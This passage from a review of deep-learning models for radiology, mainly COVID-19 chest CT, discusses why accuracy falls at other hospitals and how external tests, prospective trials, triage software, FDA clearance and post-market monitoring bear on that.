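Differences in the mix of patients or the definition of the disease also change the result. In the X-ray study of saliency maps, the average AUC was higher on one external dataset (0.893) than on the internal data (0.829). This is probably because several readers had agreed on the external labels, whereas a program had extracted the internal labels from written reports.

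The most damaging cause of lower accuracy at another hospital is a shortcut that no longer works there, such as recognising the scanner. A hospital can correct a uniform shift in the scores by moving the threshold, but this doesn't help if the network relied on the scanner to rank patients, because moving the threshold leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Nine identical networks and four countries

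In *Deep Learning–Based COVID-19 Pneumonia Classification Using Chest CT Images*, Nguyen, Kay and colleagues (2021) trained nine volume-based networks of the same design on different combinations of four datasets. They split each dataset by patient.

| Source | Infected patients | Uninfected patients | AUC of a network trained and tested on this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT Southwestern, United States | 101 | 118 with signs of another infection, 118 without | 0.826 |
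| Six hospitals in China | 929 | 964 with other pneumonia, 849 with normal lungs | 0.988 |
| One centre in Iran | 95 | 282 with normal lungs | 0.873 |
| Municipal hospitals in Moscow | 856 | None used | – |

The three networks trained on a single source had AUCs between 0.405 and 0.570 on datasets not used to train them. The networks trained on several sources did no better, with AUCs between 0.380 and 0.540. One of them, trained on American and Iranian scans, had accuracies of 90% and 94% on new patients from those two sources, but 53% on the Chinese data.

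Differences in image format probably contributed. Most scans had the scanner's full range of values, but some of the Chinese ones had only 256 shades of grey. Nguyen and colleagues rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1, but the same tissue can still have different values in the two formats. For example, lung tissue at −800 on the Hounsfield scale has a brightness of 0.08 in a scan that runs from −1,000 to 1,500, and 0.37 in an image saved with the lung window that Ko and colleagues used.

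Slice thickness also varied, from 0.9 to 3 millimetres in the American data and from 1 to 5 millimetres in the Chinese data. Nguyen and colleagues padded short scans with blank slices and cut long ones into blocks of 128, instead of rescaling all scans to one thickness. The same patch of pneumonia could therefore span five times as many slices in one scan as in another.

The 256-shade format can't be the whole explanation. Nguyen and colleagues report it only for some Chinese scans, and the networks also failed between the American and Iranian datasets. The choice of controls can't fully explain the failures either. A network trained only on normal controls, as in Iran, might well mistake other infections for COVID-19 in the United States. But the American network was trained on the harder controls, so the normal Iranian lungs should have been easy for it to classify, and they were not.

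Shortcuts may explain part of the rest. At UT Southwestern, doctors ordered CT for infected patients mostly to investigate worsening breathing or to look for blood clots in the lungs, and looking for clots usually requires contrast dye. The controls had their scans in 2019, for a wider range of reasons. A network could have used the dye as a clue. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the 0.988 is partly due to the network recognizing one of the six Chinese hospitals, but nobody can check because the public data do not show which hospital each scan came from.

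The Moscow data show the shortcut problem most clearly. Nguyen and colleagues excluded Moscow patients without visible pneumonia because some may have been infected, so all the remaining Moscow scans were positive. Adding these scans to the training data lowered performance on the other three datasets, probably because the networks learned to recognise Moscow scans instead of disease.

One hopeful result is that adding Iranian scans to the American training data raised the AUC on American patients from 0.826 to 0.937, even though a network trained on Iranian scans alone performed close to chance on those patients. The Iranian scans may have contained information that a network could use only after also training on American scans. However, the American test set had 20 infected and 48 uninfected patients, so an AUC of 0.826 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.95. The published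 margin of 0.024 is much narrower because it covers random variation within the network but not the uncertainty from testing so few patients.

### The same Brazilian images on two other datasets

Silva, Luz and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 detection in CT images with deep learning*, tested a network on a Brazilian collection of 2,482 slices. Its accuracy was 98.5% with a random split and 86.6% when they kept each patient's slices together. Combining each patient's slices into one diagnosis by voting gave 89.6%. When they trained on the Brazilian slices and tested on 203 images from COVID-CT, accuracy fell to 56.16%, or 114 correct answers. Labelling every image negative would have given 105 correct answers. When they trained on COVID-CT and tested on the Brazilian slices, accuracy was 45%.

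The paper's summary describes a fall in accuracy from 87.68% to 56.16%, which other papers often repeat. Both figures come from the same 203 test images, but from networks with different training data. The network that scored 87.68% was trained on COVID-CT itself, and its score was the best among several designs and image sizes on those test images. The results for the network trained on Brazilian slices are more informative. Its accuracy fell about 12 points, from 98.5% to 86.6%, when no patient was in both the training and test sets, and another 30 points, to 56%, when it was tested on COVID-CT.

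Silva and colleagues concluded that the ability of these models to work on other data was "far from acceptable". Horry and colleagues found that this ability depends heavily on which other data are used. They trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, on each of four datasets with six variants of image processing, then tested each of the 24 networks on the three datasets it had not been trained on. The networks trained on the Brazilian slices scored 50% to 51% on COVID-CT, much as Silva's had, but 81% to 86% on COVIDNet-CT-2A. COVID-CT consists largely of pictures from preprints, so a low score on it is weaker evidence of how a network would do at another hospital.

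The 86% is the best of many results on the test data, but picking the best made little difference because all six variants came close to it. Selection matters much more in the opposite direction, where networks trained on COVIDNet-CT-2A scored from 61% to 84% on the Brazilian slices, depending on the processing.

Horry and colleagues attribute the success of the Brazilian data to having positive and negative images from the same hospitals and slices from many levels of the chest. Their own Iranian dataset also drew both classes from one hospital, but it contained only a single middle slice from each of 1,245 patients. Networks trained on it scored 78% to 86% on images from that hospital and 50% to 68% on images from elsewhere, so careful collection at one hospital does not ensure that a network will work at others. The explanation about slice levels is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis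 because the comparison covers only four datasets, which differ in many ways.

They also applied the networks to the Moscow scans, which radiologists had graded by how much of the lung was affected. A combination of two networks gave an average COVID-19 score of 25% to scans without visible pneumonia and 96% to scans in the worst group. The trend is encouraging, but the worst group contains only two patients. The 684 patients with mild disease had an average score of 32%, barely above the 25% for scans without visible pneumonia, so the model would probably miss many of them.

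### Models that held up better

Harmon and colleagues wanted a model that would work in new places, so their study included COVID-19 scans from China, Italy and Japan. Only 15 of the 1,337 test patients came from a hospital that had supplied no training or validation scans, so the AUC of 0.949 is weak evidence that they succeeded, though it is sometimes taken as such. All 15 had COVID-19, and the models detected eight or nine of them. With so few patients, the sensitivity at that hospital could be from about 30% to 80%. Ten of the 15 had advanced pneumonia, which may have looked unlike the earlier disease common in the training data.

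In a second, more informative experiment, Harmon and colleagues removed all the Japanese patients from the training data, retrained the models and tested them on those patients. One model detected 87 of 109 (80%) and the other 74 (68%). Sensitivity dropped noticeably, but both models still detected most of the patients. The first model's overall AUC fell only from 0.949 to 0.941, because most of the test patients still came from hospitals represented in the training data. All the Japanese patients were infected, so the experiment can't show how many false alarms the models would give in Japan. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their test was limited because almost all the infected patients in the study came from outside the United States, while many controls came from American hospitals.

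Kataoka and colleagues ran the most realistic of these tests. They took consecutive patients from 11 Japanese hospitals who had both a CT and an RT-PCR test for suspected COVID-19 between January and May 2020. Of the 720 they could analyse, 343 were infected. The model's AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.978 on the data used to tune it. The lower of two thresholds fixed in advance gave a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 43%, and the higher gave about 72% for both.

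Part of the gap must come from differences between the patients. In the development data, infected and uninfected patients came from different sources, and many of the uninfected patients were participants in lung cancer screening. In the new test, a doctor had tested every patient for COVID-19. Kataoka and colleagues also point to the severity of the new patients' pneumonia.

The network had learned more than how to recognise hospitals, though. Kataoka and colleagues also ran it on 150 pre-pandemic scans of other inflammatory lung diseases, from one of the hospitals that had supplied COVID-19 cases. It classified 69 of 70 patients with one common pattern of lung scarring as not having COVID-19, but only 12 of 30 with organising pneumonia, which closely resembles COVID-19 on CT.

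Two other models performed only slightly worse on patients from other hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) describes a network by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that distinguished COVID-19 from influenza and normal lungs, with an AUC of 0.91 in internal testing and 0.90 in external testing. *Assisting scalable diagnosis automatically via CT images in the combat against COVID-19* reports that its system had an accuracy of 94.3% in the developers' own test, and a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 88.5% when used in six hospitals. The controls in both training sets included other kinds of pneumonia, which should make easy shortcuts less useful. However, the Chinese dataset in Nguyen's study also had such controls, and the network trained on it failed elsewhere.

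A low external score can also mean that the new patients are hard for anyone to diagnose. Having a radiologist read the same scans helps separate the two explanations. In *Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Pneumonia CT Using AI Analysis*, a software prototype had a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 50% among 144 patients, many with other pneumonias. A radiologist had the same sensitivity but a specificity of 97.2%. The scans evidently contained the information needed to rule out COVID-19, but the software did not use it.

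### How large the fall usually is

Drops to an AUC of 0.5 are unusual in radiology as a whole. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms published between 2015 and 2021. Seventy (81%) did worse on outside data, compared with the roughly half expected from chance alone. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms, including 21 for which it fell by at least 0.10.

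A review in *Radiology artificial intelligence* could compare models' internal test results with their results on patients from other hospitals in 77 studies. Performance was 6% lower on average for patients from other hospitals, and the changes ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction. In 60 of the studies, performance fell by 10% or less.

Suleman and colleagues looked at more recent work on CT and MRI, but only six studies met their criteria. AUC fell by a median of about 0.03 on external data, though specificity could fall much further. A network for detecting broken neck bones on CT had similar sensitivity in internal and external tests (85% and 86%), while its specificity dropped from 94% to 70% in the external test, on older trauma patients. Only 50 patients in that test had no fracture, so the 70% has a confidence interval of 56% to 81%.

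These averages probably understate the problem, because researchers with a good model are more likely to test it elsewhere and to publish if it does well. Yu and colleagues note that the external datasets were usually smaller, which makes individual falls and rises in performance less certain. They advise caution when a model does better on external data than on internal data, since the cause may be leakage or an unrepresentative test set. They found no feature of a study that predicted the size of the fall, so readers cannot safely adjust an internal result by subtracting a standard amount.

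### External tests from 2025 and 2026

Many recent CT models learn from scans paired with radiologists' reports to detect a range of abnormalities instead of one disease. Researchers commonly develop them on CT-RATE and test them on RAD-ChestCT, a set of 3,630 scans from another hospital. For CT-CLIP, an early model of this kind, *Semantically Calibrated Evidence Composition for CT Vision-Language Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.751 on CT-RATE and 0.647 on RAD-ChestCT. *Disease-Centric Vision-Language Pretraining with Hybrid Visual Encoding for 3D Computed Tomography* (2026) reports similar drops of about 10 percentage points for several models.

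Newer models score higher on both datasets, and their scores drop less from CT-RATE to RAD-ChestCT. The model in *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, from November 2026, scored 0.876 on CT-RATE and 0.827 on RAD-ChestCT. Its developers used CT-RATE to make design choices, so its CT-RATE score may be slightly high. Some of the gap may also come from the labels, which cover 18 abnormalities in CT-RATE and a different set of 16 in RAD-ChestCT.

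A large model does not necessarily transfer well to other hospitals. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) tested the released version of Merlin, a large model trained mainly on abdominal CT, on 3,002 chest scans from CT-RATE. Users put a question about an abnormality to such a model in words. The AUC was 0.66 with one wording and 0.59 with another, so the wording is part of the model, just as its threshold is. Large pretrained models for chest X-rays have been more stable. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* found that performance fell by only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points on two outside datasets.

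Developers usually run the tests on other hospitals' patients themselves. For *nnFoundation* (2026), a set of pretrained models for CT and MRI, five partner institutions adapted the models to their own tasks without the developers' involvement. The results varied more between datasets and institutions than in the developers' benchmark. This tests how useful the models are as a starting point rather than as a finished diagnostic tool, but it is closer to how other groups will use them.

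The quality of external testing varies among models built for a single task. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* presents a model that estimates from a chest CT whether the heart pumps weakly. On about 8,100 pairs of scans and heart ultrasounds from another institution, the model's AUC was 0.762, with a narrow interval of 0.753 to 0.771. The average squared error of its probabilities was 0.117. Giving every patient the overall frequency of the condition, 17%, would have produced an error of 0.144, so the probabilities were informative but not strongly so.

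By contrast, *Radiographic manifestations of pneumatosis intestinalis and construction of an AI-assisted diagnostic system* reports an external AUC of 0.931 in 106 cases. It treats the lack of a significant difference from the internal result (P = 0.412) as evidence of stability. If the cases were evenly divided between the two classes, the uncertainty in that AUC would be about ±0.05, so the comparison could easily have missed a drop of the usual size. The external test in *A transformer-based deep learning algorithm for diagnosing spinal infections* had only 30 patients and counted results by slice.

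*Human papillomavirus (HPV) prediction for oropharyngeal cancer based on CT* reports a recent case in which one model's threshold did not work well on outside patients. The model had an AUC of 0.70 and a sensitivity of 91%, but an accuracy of only 47%, because it classified too many patients as positive.

### Whether each hospital should test the model itself

A model's success at one outside hospital may be weak evidence that it will work at the next. In *Discrimination of ground-glass nodular lung adenocarcinoma pathological subtypes via transfer learning*, a lung CT model performed significantly better on one external dataset than on another.

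Accuracy can change even within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues studied a COVID-19 model for chest X-rays in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024). Its AUC was 0.76 on test patients from the first dataset, collected up to February 2021, and 0.67 on a second dataset, collected at the same institution up to January 2022.

A simple model of the problem shows how far extra hospitals help. Suppose a model's true AUC varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of τ, and each hospital's test measures it with a standard error of σ. After tests at k hospitals, the standard error of a prediction for a new one is

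√[τ²(1 + 1/k) + σ²/k].

The table uses τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.02.

| Evidence available | Uncertainty about the AUC at a new hospital (95%) |
|---|---|
| Test at 1 other hospital | ±0.14 |
| Tests at 5 other hospitals | ±0.11 |
| Tests at 20 other hospitals | ±0.10 |
| Test at the new hospital itself | ±0.04 |

Only a local test removes the uncertainty caused by variation between hospitals, however many other hospitals take part. The real uncertainty is greater than the table shows, because researchers have to estimate τ, and a single external test gives no information about it.

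This is a strong argument for local testing, but not for skipping the external test. A developer who finds an AUC of 0.5 at one outside hospital can stop, instead of leaving dozens of hospitals to discover the same failure. Small hospitals may also have too few patients for a useful local test. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 140 patients with the disease. If one in ten patients with suspected disease has it, the hospital must test about 1,400 patients.

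Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitals should expect to adjust every model to their own data, and to readjust it as patients and equipment change. A hospital can first test the unchanged model on recent consecutive patients with known diagnoses. If the AUC is acceptable but the balance of false positives and false negatives is wrong, a new threshold may be enough. If the AUC is poor, the hospital should retrain the model or not use it. The hospital must test any adjusted model on patients whose data were not used to adjust it, and repeat the test after a change of scanner, software or patient population. Only a trial can show that the model improves care, even if it performs well on the hospital's stored scans.

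### Designing an external test

With the values in the table, most of the benefit of adding hospitals comes from the first five or so. These hospitals should differ in ways that are likely to matter, such as scanner manufacturer, slice thickness and how ill patients are when they have a CT. Five hospitals that share equipment and a referral network provide much less information. Every hospital should contribute patients both with and without the disease.

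**Sample size.** Researchers should include enough patients to get the precision they need at each hospital, not only overall. About 35 patients with the disease are enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 10 percentage points. Specificity needs a similar calculation for patients without the disease.

Before the test, the researchers should freeze the model's weights, the threshold, the image processing, the rule for combining slices and any prompt. If they change any of these after seeing the results, the external patients have become validation data, and the revised model must be tested on patients from a new hospital.

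Researchers should report the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each hospital, along with the AUC within each one. A pooled AUC can be misleading. Suppose two hospitals test equal numbers of patients, and 80% have the disease at the first but only 20% at the second. A network that only identifies which hospital a scan came from will have a pooled AUC of 0.80 but an AUC of 0.5 within each hospital.

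The same breakdown by scanner and slice thickness can reveal a technical problem. Kataoka and colleagues found similar accuracy for thick and thin slices, which makes slice thickness an unlikely cause of their low AUC. *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation*, a study of bleeding in the brain, includes a dataset with mostly thin slices for this reason and uses results per scan as its main measure.

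Kataoka and colleagues also reported that their model could not process the scans of 20 of 740 patients, mostly because slices or technical records were missing or the software could not find the lungs. A hospital that uses the model will have such patients too, and someone will have to diagnose them without it.

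## Testing the model prospectively in clinical use

A retrospective study uses scans already in a hospital's archive, while a prospective one enrols patients as they arrive. Even a strict retrospective test at other hospitals does not show whether the model works on new patients, whether doctors do better with it or whether patients benefit.

More accurate readings don't always help patients. Suppose 1,000 people have a CT for a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and 100 of them have one. Radiologists find 95 of the clots on their own and 97 with software. If one of the two extra clots is too small to need treatment, and treatment saves one in ten patients who need it, the software saves one life per 10,000 scans. False alarms that lead to unnecessary blood thinners could cancel out this benefit.

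Researchers can test a model in stages, each of which answers a different question.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The software analyses every new scan, but the treating doctors don't see the output | Accuracy on consecutive patients, and how often processing fails |
| Reader study | Doctors read stored scans with and without the software | Whether their readings improve |
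| Early live evaluation | A few departments use the software in patient care | How doctors respond to it, and whether it causes delays |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or departments get the software | Whether it changes care or health |
| Monitoring | The hospital keeps checking results after adoption | Whether accuracy lasts |

### Silent running and reader studies

Running the model silently, with its output hidden from clinicians, is the safest test on new patients because it can't affect anyone's care. Its main weakness is the reference standard, usually the radiologist's report, which may miss the same lesions as the model. To find lesions that both missed, researchers need later medical records or a second reading of some scans on which the model and the radiologist agreed.

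Software can also miss disease even when its overall agreement with radiologists is high. At Northwell Health, an American hospital group, Aidoc's embolism software agreed with radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 scans, according to Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*. Agreement was 98.18% for negative scans and 93.75% for positive ones. Yet the software missed 15% of the confirmed clots, as Respiratory Therapy reports. These figures are consistent if "negative" and "positive" refer to the software's results. In that case, about one scan in ten showed a clot, and a program that called every scan negative would have agreed with the radiologists roughly 90% of the time. The software was also used for triage, so its alerts may have influenced some of the radiologists' readings.

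Reader studies usually involve few doctors. The cancer studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed had between 2 and 18 readers, with a median of 5.5. Having few cases can be an even bigger problem. In one CT study of tumours in the salivary glands, 12 junior doctors read 28 cases, of which six were malignant. Missing one malignant case lowered a reader's sensitivity by 17 percentage points, and adding readers would not have fixed this.

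Readers in a study also work without phone calls, a waiting queue or responsibility for the patient, so they may pay more attention to the software than they would on a night shift. Such a study may still reveal a trade-off. *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (2026) found that AI helped readers detect more critical abnormalities on head CT but lowered their specificity. With AI, emergency clinicians had a sensitivity comparable to that of radiologists. This could help a hospital with no radiologist at night, but only a live study can show how many unnecessary transfers and repeat scans the extra false alarms would cause.

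### Hospitals that installed COVID-19 tools

Radiology departments have used deep-learning software for COVID-19 since the outbreak began, as *Comparing Visual and Software-Based Quantitative Assessment Scores of Lungs' Parenchymal Involvement Quantification* notes. Some used it to detect the disease, and others to sort patients or to measure how much of the lungs was affected.

Gashi, Kubik-Huch and colleagues describe a detection algorithm that a Swiss radiology department used in routine practice in *Detection and characterization of COVID-19 findings in chest CT*. *Adapting for the COVID-19 pandemic in Ecuador* reports that a hospital in Quito used Huawei software for triage. The software scored each suspected patient's CT as non-severe (up to 30%), moderately severe (30–70%) or severe (above 70%). A radiologist confirmed the score, and the hospital used it to assign patients to rooms.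 The score combined the likelihood of infection with the severity of the lung findings, so a patient with severe pneumonia from another cause could have been placed among infected patients.

In Liège, doctors tested CAD4COVID-CT, a program that measures lung damage. *Automatized lung disease quantification in patients with COVID-19 as a predictive tool* reports that its measurements correlated with admission to intensive care and the need for mechanical ventilation. Measuring damage is a more modest task than diagnosis, because a swab test can show whether the patient is infected. But the correlation alone doesn't show that the measurements gave doctors information they could not have got from the patient's oxygen level or a radiologist's estimate. *Severity assessment of COVID-19 disease* addresses part of this question by comparing software with radiologists' visual scores on 611 scans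 from Italy's first wave. The study was retrospective, so it could not test whether the measurements improved treatment.

Gashi and colleagues argued that software could quickly rule out infection and help sort patients during local peaks, without a radiologist's input. This is reasonable when swabs are scarce and a fast, imperfect answer is more useful than a better one the next day. The results of Jungmann and colleagues suggest when such software would help. Their most sensitive tool gave 171 false alarms, nearly four for each infection it detected, and two of its 280 negative results were wrong. By the net-benefit calculation described earlier, the tool is useful to a doctor who would isolate a patient at a probability of infection between about 0.7% and 21%, as many doctors would early in an outbreak.

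However, one of the two radiologists in the same study detected nearly as many infections with only 56 false alarms. The emergency argument is therefore much stronger for hospitals where nobody can read the scan promptly. It is also weaker where infections are rarer. If 1% of patients were infected instead of 10%, only about one in 40 of the tool's alerts would be correct.

The tools also disagreed with each other. Jungmann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. On scans with ground-glass opacity, kappa ranged from −0.14 to 0.37 between pairs of tools. The choice of product would have changed many patients' results, but hospitals could not use the study to choose one because it did not link the results to company names. Jungmann and colleagues thought that such tools might eventually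 alert staff to patients who needed a swab, but wanted further improvement and randomised trials first.

### Whether triage software saves time

Much of the evidence from clinical use of CT models comes from triage software, which alerts radiologists to suspicious scans so that they can read them sooner. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites reading times of 8 to 14 minutes for a head CT but an average of 5.9 hours from ordering a CT in an emergency department to the radiologist's final conclusion, which leaves plenty of waiting time to reduce. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) counts eight embolism triage devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but reports that studies disagree about whether triage software saves time.

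Part of the disagreement may come from how busy the departments are. Suppose one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random, spends S minutes on each on average, and is busy for a share ρ of the time. The software moves a share f of the scans to the front of the queue. If reading times follow an exponential distribution, the average waits are

without triage: ρS / (1 − ρ)

flagged scans: ρS / (1 − fρ)

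other scans: ρS / [(1 − fρ)(1 − ρ)].

The table uses a reading time of 10 minutes and assumes that the software flags 10% of scans.

| Radiologist busy | Wait without triage | Flagged scans | Other scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 10 min | 5 min | 11 min |
| 70% | 23 min | 8 min | 25 min |
| 90% | 90 min | 10 min | 99 min |

The software saves flagged patients 80 minutes in the busiest department and five minutes in the quietest. A patient whose clot the software misses waits longer than before it was introduced.

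A shorter wait in the queue may not make the report arrive much sooner. Rothenberg and colleagues ran a prospective study of Aidoc's embolism software in Alabama, with 503 patients in the non-AI group and 1,023 in the AI group. For positive scans, the wait fell from 21.5 to 11.3 minutes, according to Diagnostic Imaging. But AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* reports that the software did not improve the radiologists' accuracy, reduce the number of clots they missed or shorten the turnaround times for exams and reports.

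Savage and colleagues found no gain for brain haemorrhage either. Their prospective study at the same university covered 9,954 head CTs from 7,371 patients in two periods of 2021 (AuntMinnie, *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*). Without AI, reports on scans with a haemorrhage took 147.1 minutes and specificity was 99.8%; with AI, the figures were 149.9 minutes and 99.3% (Enesco, *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?*). The radiologists alone were also more accurate than the software alone (Radiology Business, *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*).

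Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study was not randomised and that the researchers mostly rechecked scans on which the software and the radiologist disagreed. The accuracy figures are therefore probably too high, but this does not affect the turnaround times. In April 2026 Michelle Li of Yale University presented another null result, in which embolism triage improved neither turnaround time nor length of hospital stay (AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, 2026).

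One before-and-after study, reported in AuntMinnie's *AI improves diagnosis of acute PE, and thus patient care*, was much more positive. After a hospital introduced embolism software, the average time to notify the clinical team fell from 64.4 to 33.5 minutes, and the time to start blood thinners fell from 248 to 149.2 minutes. Treatment started 99 minutes sooner but notification came only 31 minutes sooner, so at least 68 minutes of the improvement came after the team had been notified, when the software's role was over. Changes in staffing or treatment routines may explain much of that later improvement, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from the software's.

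Wrong results also take up radiologists' time. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study in which radiologists took 1 minute 14 seconds longer to read head CTs that the software had falsely flagged. At a hospital where haemorrhages are rare, these delays may outweigh the software's benefit.

### Randomised trials

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so changes in staffing or in the mix of patients are unlikely to explain a difference between them. Hwang and colleagues used it in a trial of software that finds lung nodules. The trial included 911 people who had a low-dose chest CT at a check-up they had arranged themselves between May and September 2025, according to Radiology Business' *New real-world evidence supports the use of AI in lung cancer screening*. A radiologist read each scan either with AI or without it. The main question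 was whether AI saved time. AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* gives the results:

| | Without AI | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time per scan | 172 seconds | 187 seconds | 0.23 |
| People with any nodule detected | 32.6% | 52.9% | 0.002 |
| People with a suspicious nodule (Lung-RADS category 3 or 4) | 10.3% | 16.9% | 0.03 |
| People advised to have a follow-up scan | 7.4% | 15.3% | 0.04 |

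The software saved no time, but it led to suspicious nodules being found in 66 more people per 1,000 and another scan being advised for 79 more per 1,000. No one in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer during a median follow-up of about seven months. Some of the extra nodules may turn out to be early cancers, in which case the software will have helped, but if they are harmless it has only caused worry and additional radiation. A study that measured success by the number of nodules detected would not have revealed this problem.

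In a pilot at six European hospitals that combined nodule software with a follow-up clinic, 1.6% of flagged patients had early lung cancer (McNulty, 2026, *AI-assisted nodule detection could boost early lung cancer diagnosis*). That percentage doesn't show how many of these cancers doctors would have found without the software, or how much the clinic contributed.

Larger trials may settle the question. Veeva's *Comparing AI vs Human Reading for Lung Cancer Screening* lists a cluster-randomised trial with 7,294 participants. Such a trial randomises whole groups, such as clinics, instead of individuals. This can prevent radiologists from applying what they have learned from the software to patients in the other arm of the trial, but it gives less information per patient. A registry entry on Syfrah for a trial of AI and human reading includes deaths from lung cancer over up to five years as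 a secondary outcome.

Even 7,294 people are probably too few to show an effect on deaths. If 1% of participants died of lung cancer within five years, a trial would need about 35,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in these deaths. Researchers can more realistically measure the stage at which doctors find cancers and the number of unnecessary procedures.

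### What regulators require and companies disclose

US rules depend on what a company says its software is for. Federal regulations (eCFR) require triage software to provide "effective triage", for example by shortening the time before a doctor reviews an urgent scan. Software that helps diagnose suspected cancers must improve doctors' readings. For both types, companies must also test the software alone, with enough cases from important groups of patients and scanners to calculate confidence intervals. A company can meet these requirements with stored scans and a reader study. FDA guidance recommends prospective trials but does not require them, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026).

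Mesko (2026) reports in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, including 1,230 in radiology. The FDA had cleared 1,553 of the 1,614 through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Only 21 had gone through premarket approval, the strictest route.

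The FDA publishes a summary for each device, but many of these summaries leave out what a hospital would need to judge the test. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries of 691 devices of all kinds cleared up to July 2023.

| Information about the test | Summaries that gave it | What they reported |
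|---|---|---|
| Study design | 368 (53%) | Six randomised trials |
| Sample size | 323 (47%) | Median of 300 |
| Retrospective or prospective data | 305 (44%) | 53 used some prospective data |
| Number of sites | 127 (18%) | Median of 4 |
| Sensitivity | 166 (24%) | – |
| Specificity | 152 (22%) | – |
| Demographic characteristics | 31 (4.5%) | – |

Disclosure has improved in some respects. Of the summaries for devices cleared from 2021 onwards, 19% reported results by sex, age or another patient characteristic, compared with 2.5% for earlier devices. The share of devices with a peer-reviewed publication fell from 44% to 32%, though researchers had less time to study the newer ones.

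Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 to a registered trial, including three of the 1,059 radiology devices. Only three of the 34 trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness, while 28 measured accuracy or a similar substitute. These counts are probably too low, because the team took the registrations from links in FDA summaries, which would miss a trial that a hospital started after a device had been cleared. Even so, companies clearly seldom need such a trial to sell a radiology device.

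In October 2025, Harrison.ai, a developer of radiology software, petitioned the FDA to let companies that already had a cleared product of a given type release others without premarket review, under certain conditions. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company argues that the gap between the US and other countries is harming patients, and that the petition was meant to give doctors more comprehensive support without reducing safeguards. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that prospective trials were still lacking and that the exemption would also cover entirely new products.

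The FDA refused the exemption request for radiology AI devices on 1 April 2026, citing variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, for one type of device, the FDA had put on hold every application it eventually cleared over several years, in each case partly because of faults in the performance testing or its results. Many of the applicants already had a cleared product, so experience with one device had not ensured sound testing of the next.

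### Monitoring after adoption

Harrison.ai also argued in its petition that radiologists would readily notice if a product became less accurate. The FDA disagreed because doctors often don't know the true diagnosis when they see the software's output, and may need a biopsy to find out. A hospital therefore has to collect final diagnoses and compare them with the output regularly.

A fall in sensitivity can take a long time to detect when a hospital sees few patients with the disease. Suppose a hospital sees ten such patients each month and investigates if the software misses at least six of the 30 in a quarter. If sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, the hospital has a 57% chance of investigating in any one quarter. If sensitivity is still 90%, it will investigate in 7% of quarters anyway. Hospitals that use the same version of the software can pool their results to detect a general fault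 sooner, but they should also check each hospital's results separately in case a new scanner has caused a fault at only one of them.

Software updates also need local testing. A US rule of June 2026 covers software that takes measurements from images and has an FDA-reviewed plan for future changes. Its label must include a version history and explain how the company will tell users about each change. A hospital can then repeat its local test for each new version.

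Recalls are too slow and too rare to replace local checks. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices, after a median of 458 days on the market. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without one. This doesn't prove that better testing prevents recalls, because the rate also varied with device type, from 2.1% for software alone to 12.1% for products that combine software with hardware. After adjustment for such differences, devices with no information about a clinical study had an estimated recall risk 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference in risk.

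## What a study must report, and whether checklists work

Readers can check a study's patients, data split and threshold only if the researchers describe them. A reporting guideline lists the details a paper should contain, and is most useful when a study is sound but poorly described. A complete description doesn't make a flawed study's results more reliable, but it lets readers find the flaw. Reviewers then need a separate risk-of-bias tool to judge how far the flaw could have distorted the results.

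A study can be reported well but done badly, or the reverse. If researchers split their data by slice and say so clearly, they have reported the split properly, but their accuracy will still be too high. Some COVID-19 papers failed the 2021 team's CLAIM screen for omitting details that were in their public code, so the work itself may have been sound.

### The main guidelines and bias tools

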